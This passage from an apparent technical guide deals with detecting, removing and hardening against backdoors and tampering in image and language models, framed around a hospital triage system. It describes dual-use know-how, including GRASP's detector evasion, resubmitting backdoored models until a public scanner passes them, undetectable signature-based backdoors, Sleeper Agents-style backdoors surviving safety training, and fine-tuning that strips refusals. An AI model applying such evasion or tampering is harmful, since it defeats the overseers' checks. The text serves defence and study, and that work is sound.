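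In the early rounds, the models classified street signs, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. Some triggers worked only on one category of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, to defeat detectors that look for a small patch.

For each round, research teams received some models with the answers and used them to develop a detector. They submitted the detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. NIST kept a third set of models to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

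The main metric was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor, without running the model. The tester collects models of the same kind as the candidate, some clean and some with known backdoors. A program then summarises each layer of each model with a few dozen numbers, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and measures of how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. The tester trains a simple classifier to recognise which summaries tend to go with a backdoor, then applies it to the candidate's summaries.

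One version, from the University of California San Diego, examines only the final layer, which has a row of weights for each category. The model chooses the category whose row responds most strongly. If a trigger can send any image to one category, that category's row has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, so it accumulates large positive weights. Suppose the rows of a five-category model add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.8. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range: (5.8 − 2.2) / (5.8 − 1.9) = 0.92. This is suspicious because it exceeds 0.71, the threshold for five values at the 95 per cent level. The method suits triggers that work on every category, since one that affects only stop signs, for example, would leave a weaker trace.

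If the developer fine-tuned the candidate from a public model, the tester can subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because the units in a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can do the same calculation with their weights in different places. To address this, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size. On a set of traffic-sign models trained from scratch, sorting raised the detection AUC from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. On fine-tuned street-sign models, where the order was already consistent, sorting usually made detection worse.

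Weight analysis is quick. One team's program checked all the models in a round on malicious PDF files in about ten minutes. The method's main weakness is large models. When the same team held the data and trigger type constant, detection became less accurate as the models grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes instead of the fewer, bigger ones that a small network needs. Reese and colleagues advise some caution about this trend because larger models also give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more example models, and because different network designs are not strictly comparable.

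The result is also only a suspicion score. It does not identify the trigger, so a developer who denies planting a backdoor has no specific evidence to respond to.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input pattern that causes it. The two-weight model from the discussion of fine-tuning shows why this can succeed where random testing fails. Its urgency score is ax + bt, with a = 1 for the signs of a collapsed lung and b = −5 for the white square. An X-ray of a collapsed lung scores 1, and a tester looks for the smallest change that brings the score below 0.5. Fading those signs would mean reducing x by more than 0.5. Adding a white square at just over a tenth of its full strength is enough, because a tenth brings the score to exactly 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The tester can calculate this from the weights even if no X-ray has ever contained a white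 square. But in the dormant version of the backdoor, a final weight of zero cancels everything, so no change to the input affects the score and the calculation finds nothing.

With a real image model, the tester takes some clean images, chooses a target category and adds the same random pattern to every image. A program calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to push the model's answers towards the target, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats. This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pattern changes. A penalty for size keeps the pattern small.

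The tester does the same for every category and compares the results. If most categories need a pattern that covers a third of the image and one needs a pattern that covers only a small corner, that category is probably the attacker's target. The tester then adds the recovered pattern to fresh images to see how often it works.

Scanning is slow mainly because it requires so many searches. If a trigger may affect only one category, the tester has to search every pair of original and target categories, or 9,900 pairs for a model with 100 categories. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced the work with K-Arm, a method that runs each search briefly and then gives more time to those where the pattern is shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two older methods. For models that locate several objects in a picture, older scanners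 took an average of 50 hours per model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. The team's specialised scanner took a few hundred seconds.

Searching for triggers in text takes an extra step because a program cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. PICCOLO, from the same team, replaces the unknown trigger word with a blend of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. It treats the words with the largest shares as possible triggers and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, so it does not have to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 text models, it achieved an AUC of about 0.9.

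### How well the detectors worked

In the nine image and text rounds between June 2020 and January 2022, the best trigger inversion scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. The table compares the two approaches in later rounds where Reese and colleagues give scores for both.

| Models in the round | Best AUC from weight analysis | Best AUC from trigger inversion or a related method |
|---|---|---|
| Street-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
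| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two rounds on object detectors are the most informative. The 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, so the practice models closely resembled the test models. The 2023 round used several datasets and designs, and the best weight analysis score fell to 0.75. The score for trigger inversion fell much less, probably because it examines each model's behaviour instead of comparing its weights with those of other models. An authority that receives candidates from many developers faces conditions more like those of the 2023 round.

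A detector that scores well on some models may score poorly on others, even within one type of task. The test team ran the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two rounds, and many did badly. One team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models than its earlier ones, so improvement is possible. An authority that adopts a published detector should still first try it on medical image models in which its own staff have planted backdoors.

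One of the TrojAI teams suggests screening models quickly with weight analysis and then using trigger inversion to look for firmer evidence. This saves computing time, but a backdoored model that passes the first step never gets the second.

### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes recovers a pattern that reliably changes a model's answer even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. Their example is a model that learned to associate cows with grass because the cows in its training photographs always stood on grass. An attacker could exploit that association much like a planted trigger. The chest drains in the hospital's X-rays could cause a similar flaw.

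Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI. Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, is designed to distinguish them from planted backdoors. It compares the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with those that ordinarily distinguish the two categories. Suppose two men, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. A pattern that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian by changing his nose is probably natural, because it relies on a real difference between them. A pattern that works through some unrelated feature is more likely to be a backdoor. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one older scanner by 17 to 41 per cent, depending on the test.

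The distinction helps an authority decide whether to suspect the developer. In either case, it should save the recovered pattern for testing any repair.

Because of natural trojans, an authority should also expect somewhat worse scores than TrojAI's. The test team trained accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, so that planted backdoors would be easier to tell from ordinary weaknesses. Candidates from developers who took less care will probably produce more false alarms.

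### Searching language models

Two teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first round on large language models. But Reese and colleagues call these models an unsolved security challenge and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

The perfect scores come from only 12 test models. If six of these had backdoors and a detector caught all six, the exact formula gives an upper bound on its miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39 per cent. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. The test team had trained each model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. In one example the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model completed the phrase when given only the first word.

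BAIT, the Purdue and Massachusetts team's method for language models, uses this kind of memorisation. It searches for the attacker's chosen output rather than the trigger. It adds one token from the vocabulary to the end of each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks which token the model predicts next. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but if the added token is the first of a memorised malicious reply, the model may predict the rest with high confidence whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore starts from about 50,000 single tokens instead of 6 × 10¹⁸ possible triggers. In the team's own tests on 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

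*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes a related scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then inserts the fragments into ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's outputs become much less varied. It also checks attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its input, because a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed output.

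Both methods would have more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, because the code differs from task to task. The trigger can also be something other than a phrase. Members of TrojAI's test team have edited a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acted as the trigger. In the attack by Wen and colleagues, the trigger was the length of the input, so a scanner that looks for suspicious words would find nothing. A clean scan of a language model is therefore useful evidence that it has no backdoor linking a memorised phrase to a fixed reply, but much weaker evidence that it has no other kind of backdoor.

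### What a warning or a pass is worth

An approving body also has to decide what to do when a detector flags a model. Suppose it screens 10,000 candidate models, of which 1 per cent have a backdoor. The detector catches 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| Illustrative screening | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
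| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All models | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, have a backdoor. Rejecting every flagged model would be unfair to many honest developers, so the body should investigate before it decides. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.1 per cent, which makes a model that passes roughly a tenth as likely to have a backdoor as an untested one.

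A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged models, would flag 81 of the backdoored ones and about 25 of the clean ones. About 77 per cent of the models flagged twice would have a backdoor. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because a natural trojan may well cause both to make the same mistake. If the body approved every model that the second detector cleared, the number of missed backdoors would rise from 10 to 19.

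The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real rate. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 500 of the flagged models would have one.

These calculations also ignore that an attacker, unlike a disease, can respond to the test. If the detector is public, the attacker can plant a backdoor, run the detector and start again whenever it raises an alarm. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping detection, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one backdoored model that passes. If every attacker did this until they succeeded, all 100 backdoored models would pass, and about 1 per cent of the models that passed would have a backdoor, the same as before the screening. Every flagged model would be a false alarm.

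An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat a particular detection method. A TrojAI team from Indiana University found that trigger inversion succeeds partly because a typical backdoored model still reacts to slightly altered versions of its trigger, which lets a search approach the trigger gradually. Their attack, GRASP, makes this reaction drop off more sharply as the trigger is altered, so a search gets little indication that it is close. GRASP evaded trigger inversion methods without making the backdoor less effective.

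The approving body can make it harder for attackers to adapt to its tests by keeping at least one detector private, limiting the number of submissions, and telling developers whether a model failed but not by how much. An attacker can still test against all the public methods, so the body should not treat a public scanner's published detection rate as the chance of catching a capable attacker.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

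*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited computing power could find these backdoors, but no such tester exists.

Their first result concerns testers who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the weights. The attacker adds a routine to the model that checks for a digital signature, like those that publishers use to sign files. In an X-ray, the attacker could hide the signature in tiny variations of brightness. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid for the rest of the image, and otherwise behaves normally. Only the attacker has the private key needed to create these signatures. If secure digital signatures exist,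 as most cryptographers believe, no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

The result applies to any classifier, but someone who can read the whole network might notice the routine, so an approving body has good reason to insist on receiving the weights.

The second result applies even when testers have both the weights and the training data, but only to certain simple kinds of network. In the main example, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden direction, which serves as the key to the backdoor. A tester could distinguish them from ordinary random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof does not cover the deep networks that developers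 use for medical images, though somebody might extend it to them.

The proofs show what a very skilled attacker could build, but they don't mean that backdoors in general are undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors of more ordinary kinds. The second construction depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers, so it would fail if the authority supplied them and checked that the developer had used them.

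It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that this could be practical, and TrojAI added rounds on repairing models in its final year. An authority that cannot rule out a hidden backdoor can therefore still try to remove one.

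## Hardening the model

After testing its candidate model and searching it for backdoors, the health authority can strengthen the model against plausible attacks on a triage system, or ask the developer to do so, before approving it. Most of these measures change the weights, so the authority must then record a new fingerprint and repeat its tests. It must also decide which threats to spend money on, because training that protects a model against altered images may leave a backdoor intact.

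### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a model resist adversarial examples is to train it on them. The developer looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an X-ray, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The attacker adds a change δ to the X-ray, and f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered image. The loss L measures how wrong that output is. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and the developer sets a limit on it, ε. The "max" finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss. E averages that loss over the training images, and the "min" finds the weights that make this average lowest.

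No computer can try every permitted change, so a program approximates the worst one. It calculates which way to change each pixel's value to raise the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats. It then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. With a ten-step search, each training step needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one.

Suppose a model gives an image of a collapsed lung a score of 1 by adding up faint clues from 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.02, and marks any score above 0.5 as urgent. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 3 per cent of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.6, and the system ranks the patient as routine. If the model instead relied on 50 pixels along the edge of the lung, each with a weight of 0.1, the same attack would lower the score by only 50 × 0.1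 × 0.03 = 0.15. Adversarial training makes the model rely more on the edge of the lung and less on the faint clues. This often reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, because the faint clues were useful.

In CIFAR-10 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, hardening the model lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about nine percentage points. Researchers have since raised the best accuracy on adversarial versions of these images from 57 per cent to above 70, but many attacks still work.

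The Australian Signals Directorate and its seven partner agencies recommend adversarial training to make models more resilient to unusual or malicious inputs. They say it can also improve a model's overall performance. That may be true for some tasks, but the CIFAR-10 results are a good reason for a hospital to remeasure accuracy on ordinary inputs after the training.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a system will resist harmful changes to an image, because a better search might find one that the training program missed. Randomised smoothing can prove, for each image, that no change below a certain size would alter the system's answer.

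The computer makes many copies of an X-ray, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p_A on a noisy copy, and the runner-up has a probability of at most p_B, the answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

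The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a wide cloud still overlaps heavily with its old position. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the winner's position on the bell curve drops by at most d/σ and the runner-up's rises by at most the same amount. In the example, a distance of 0.64 allows a shift of 0.64/0.5 = 1.28, which can bring both to zero, or half the votes each. At any shorter distance, the winner stays ahead.

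A radius of 0.64 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel can change by up to 0.64/224, or about 0.3 per cent of the brightness range, which nobody would see. Turning a patch of three by three pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of √9 = 3, almost five times the radius.

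Adding more noise increases the radius R only if the model can still classify the images reliably. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent for the top two classes, R is 0.58. Doubling the noise increases R very little if the top class's probability drops to 90 per cent. Noise with σ = 0.5 could easily hide the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing every time someone uses the model. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, that answer's true share is at least 99.7 per cent by the 3/n rule, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.4. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to about 2.0.

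Adversarial training and smoothing both define a small change by arithmetic on pixels, which doesn't match what a radiologist would call small. Tilting an X-ray by a few degrees or using a new scanner with a different contrast setting changes many pixels without changing the diagnosis. A sticker completely changes a few pixels. A developer can add tilted images and stickers to the training data, but has to anticipate each kind of change. The smoothing proof also shows only that an answer is stable, so a model that confidently misses a collapsed lung can receive a large radius for the wrong answer.

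### Repairing an image model that has a backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place because the clean images never trigger it. A repair has to remove the backdoor without ruining the model, and Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI programme scored both in a single number called fidelity:

fidelity = [(S₀ − S₁) / S₀] × (A₁ / A₀).

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score measures only the loss of accuracy. This matters to an authority that repairs every candidate model as a precaution, since most of those models probably had no backdoor.

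Pruning removes weights or units that seem to implement the backdoor. A defender can recover a likely trigger by trigger inversion, find the units that respond to it and set their weights to zero. This should work well when some units respond only to the trigger, as in the traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues built, but in many networks the same units also help classify ordinary images. In a 2024 TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple pruning method had a fidelity of 0.52. After pruning, the triggers still worked 24 per cent of the time, and clean models were only 51 per cent accurate.

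Some fine-tuning methods are designed specifically to remove backdoors. Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its proper task. It then retrains the model on the task using a small set of correctly labelled images. The defender does not need to know the trigger. A method from the University of California San Diego replaces the final layer with a fixed, highly symmetrical set of weights and retrains the rest of the model on a little clean data. It is based on the observation that backdoors disturb a symmetry that normally develops during training. Reese and colleagues call both methods promising, but point out that clean data can be expensive in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

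Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher, on clean inputs. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, the teacher never demonstrates the malicious behaviour, so the student has little opportunity to learn it. Reese and colleagues cite a related method that neutralised backdoors by having a teacher guide a student's fine-tuning, using only 5 per cent of the clean training data. Distillation is less safe if an attacker can influence the inputs. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can pass a backdoor on to the student by tampering with what a teacher agent reads while it produces training examples.

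The eight agencies group pruning, compression and fine-tuning as "model refining", which they say can reduce some poisoning attacks but often worsens performance. Changing the weights can also scramble pieces of a malicious program that an attacker has hidden among them. Refining is a sensible precaution, but the pruning result shows how much it can hurt performance. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, so a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

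### Removing backdoors from language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) showed that some planted backdoors survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For a language model, adversarial training means finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to respond properly to them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026), adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

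Researchers have since found much more effective repairs, though mostly under conditions that favour the defender. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two language models with about 4 billion weights. Half used triggers like those in *Sleeper Agents*. About 99 per cent of the time, a trigger made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into computer code.

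Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the backdoors' average success rate to 69 per cent in one model and 65 per cent in the other. The rates varied widely between backdoors, with standard deviations of more than 40 percentage points, so fine-tuning probably removed some almost completely and left others nearly intact. A defender who saw it remove one known backdoor would therefore learn little about whether it would remove another.

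NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, edits the weights directly. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and average its internal signals, which are long lists of numbers, for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, b, in which the trigger pushes the model. They then change the weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything in that direction. In the simplest version, with b scaled to a length of 1, each column of weights w becomes

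w − (b · w)b.

For example, if b = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 2), then b · w = 2.2 and the new column is (1 − 1.32, 2 − 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24). Its dot product with b is −0.192 + 0.192 = 0, so the column no longer contributes to the backdoor.

This simple edit also makes the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusal. In one test, the edit raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. The full version of NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to 6 points.

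NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate to 1.7 per cent in one model and 5 per cent in the other, and reduced general ability by less than 1 per cent on average. It stopped the code attacks completely. Backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests were the hardest to remove, and one still worked 15.5 per cent of the time, probably because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusals.

NEEDLE's major limitation is that the defender must already know the trigger. It is useful after a scanner has found one, but not as a precaution against an undiscovered backdoor. The best results without this knowledge were less dependable. CROW, a rival method that does not need the trigger, reduced attack success to 5 per cent in one model but left it at 63 per cent in the other. The first model also lost about 15 per cent of its general ability.

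Huang and colleagues tested an approach for a defender who does not know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This is meant to remove the unknown backdoor along with the known one. In about 56 per cent of 115 experiments on agents built from a language model with 8 billion weights, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the defender's harmless action instead of the attacker's.

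The unlearning step removed most of the remaining backdoors. Afterwards, the original attack worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In the version where the agent carried on with its task, unlearning lowered ordinary task success by about 4 percentage points. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, they were harder to erase at first, but the full procedure still removed 19 of 21.

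These are the most encouraging results so far for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but they come from one model and a small set of triggers. The researchers also trained the agents to write a particular phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, and similar triggers shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and the shared phrases may have made it easier for the defender's training to affect the original backdoor. After one successful repair, traces of the original trigger were still detectable in the model's internal signals.

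An authority that finds a deliberately planted backdoor should usually reject the model, even if a repair seems to work. Whoever planted it had access to the weights or the training data and may have planted others. Repair makes more sense for natural trojans, such as a false association with chest drains, and as a precaution for models that have already passed the other checks.

### Safety training and later tampering

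A language model, unlike an X-ray classifier, may receive many harmful requests. Developers use safety training to teach the model to refuse them, fine-tuning it on examples of refusals and rewarding good responses. The results vary widely, as CAISI found when it tried the same jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's model and its US rivals.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A hospital can detect tampering with its own approved copy by checking the fingerprint, so the main concern is what other people do with their copies. Even ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

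*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with published weights against nine kinds of tampering attacks. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result from those that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10 per cent. It scored responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

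Five of the 21 models had extra defences, but none of the five withstood all nine attacks. One came from TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training in which the developer simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights to make it fail. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of similar defences. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. An approving body should therefore give little weight to a developer's own figure, especially if the developer tried only one group of settings.

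### Filtering the pretraining data

Safety training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep the model from learning it by filtering the pretraining data to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter first searched documents for listed keywords. About 92 per cent contained too few to need further review. A small language model then judged the rest, using less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version discarded every document the keyword search flagged, without this second step. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous subjects but performed about as well in other fields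 as those trained on unfiltered text.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about these subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal signals when it deals with a harmful subject.

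Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool could add to its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two work well together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Training models on false biology gave no clear benefit and often increased their scores on the dangerous subjects.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They made a change to a filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same, then trained it on questions about the dangerous subjects. The table shows its scores after 293 training updates, averaged over three runs.

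| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the preparatory change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than halved it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. They also prove that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their proof uses an artificial model that contains none of the target information but learns the task in one step.

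Their proof is a good reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee, but their experiment doesn't show that it is useless. The filtered model still scored 6 points lower on new questions, although this gap is uncertain with only three runs. Some of the improvement may also reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the public version of the same test. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers instead of questions, so the two studies measure somewhat different things. An attacker could use either kind of training.

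Even 10,000 steps are a small obstacle to an attacker with money. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative rate of $3 per processor per hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has described testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

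Data has to be filtered before pretraining, so an approving body must choose a developer who did this and check that the filter did not remove anything the model's users need. A hospital that wants a language model to answer questions about infectious disease may need some of the virology that a strict filter would discard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a useful document may contain only a few dangerous passages. *DETER* (2026) explores using the dangerous text to repeatedly train the model away from the subject during pretraining, so that the subject is harder to teach the model later.

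### Protection around the model

Limiting a system's permissions offers some protection whatever the model's weights contain. The eight agencies advise organisations to give software only the permissions its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The triage system needs only to read X-rays and reorder a list. If it cannot delete records or send email, a backdoor cannot make it do so, though it could still move an urgent patient to the bottom of the list.

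The agencies also recommend monitoring inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. One TrojAI team blurred images before classifying them, because triggers often consist of sharp, fine detail, but blurring could also remove detail that a radiologist needs. Another team, from SRI, built a program that compares a model's internal signals for each new image with those for 300 reference images and corrects the signals if they look wrong. Its fidelity was at least 0.94, far better than that of pruning. But the team had trained the program on 288 similar models, half of them with backdoors, and in a separate test, using reference images from a different source raised the attack success rate from 18 to 29 per cent.

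Filters that look for odd inputs fail when the trigger looks ordinary. Wen and colleagues tried to stop their length-based backdoor by removing unlikely words from the input. Even at the most aggressive setting, the attack still worked 90.5 per cent of the time, and the filter helped slightly only because it made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor.

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) reviewed the defences then available for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They concluded that an attacker who adapts may get round any single published defence, so organisations have to combine several. The later results on tampering support this conclusion. The hospital could sensibly combine an adversarially trained model that can only reorder the list with a radiologist who regularly checks a few of the X-rays at the bottom.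 More tests would be needed to find out whether the hardening survives the hospital's own fine-tuning.

| Measure | Threat | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Slightly altered inputs | Best scores on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs are above 70%, up from none without it | Several times the training computation and often some ordinary accuracy | Stronger attacks and kinds of change not used in training |
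| Randomised smoothing | Slightly altered inputs | A proof for each image, within a small radius | Many runs per image, and noise that hides detail | Stickers, tilted images and stable wrong answers |
| Pruning | Backdoors | Fidelity of 0.52 in a TrojAI test | Heavy loss of accuracy in that test | Triggers still worked 24% of the time |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Backdoors | Average attack success fell from 99% to between 65 and 69% in two language models | A trustworthy dataset | Some backdoors survive |
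| Distillation | Backdoors | A related method needed only 5% of the clean training data | Training another model | An attacker may influence the teacher's inputs |
| NEEDLE | Backdoors with a known trigger | Average attack success fell from 99% to between 2 and 5% | Less than 1% of general ability on average | Cannot remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown |
| Planting and unlearning a second backdoor | Backdoors with an unknown trigger | Original attack success below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 points of task success in one version | Tested on one model, with internal traces left in an example |
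| Safety training | Harmful requests | Compliance under one jailbreak ranged from 8 to 94% | Further training on examples of good responses | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Hostile fine-tuning | The best defences withstood several hundred steps in outside tests | Extra training against simulated attacks | All five models with extra defences failed against at least one attack |
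| Filtering pretraining data | Dangerous knowledge and hostile fine-tuning | Withstood 10,000 steps, but a later attack recovered much of the lost score in 293 | Under 1% of training computation, and possible loss of useful text | Information in the prompt, and attacks that speed up relearning |
| Least privilege and monitoring | Harm from any failure or attack | Limits what a faulty system can do, but a word filter left one backdoor 90.5% effective | Staff time and some lost convenience | Harm within the system's permitted task |

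## Adapting an approved model and testing it again

The health authority approved one exact set of weights, and fine-tuning on the hospital's own X-rays changes them. Even a small change can undo hardening or safety training while barely affecting ordinary accuracy, so the hospital has to repeat the approval tests. A regulator may also want to review the adapted model.

### The common changes and what they alter

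Full fine-tuning can move every weight, so it can change any behaviour.

LoRA freezes a layer's original grid of weights, W, and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA of rank 32 trains only 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6 per cent as many.

Merging combines models without further training. A developer takes a model fine-tuned for a skill such as mathematics, subtracts the weights of its base model, and adds a fraction of the difference to the weights of the model they are adapting. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.58 in the mathematics model, adding six tenths of the difference to a weight of 0.50 in the model being adapted gives 0.548.

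Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to lower precision. At 4 bits, each weight in a group can take only sixteen values, so 0.548 might become 0.5 or 0.6.

New instructions and new tools leave the weights alone, but they change what the model reads and what it can do.

| Change | What it alters | Does the approved weights file still match its fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | No |
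| LoRA | A small set of added weights, often in a separate file | Yes, if the addition stays separate |
| Merging | Every weight on which the models differ | No |
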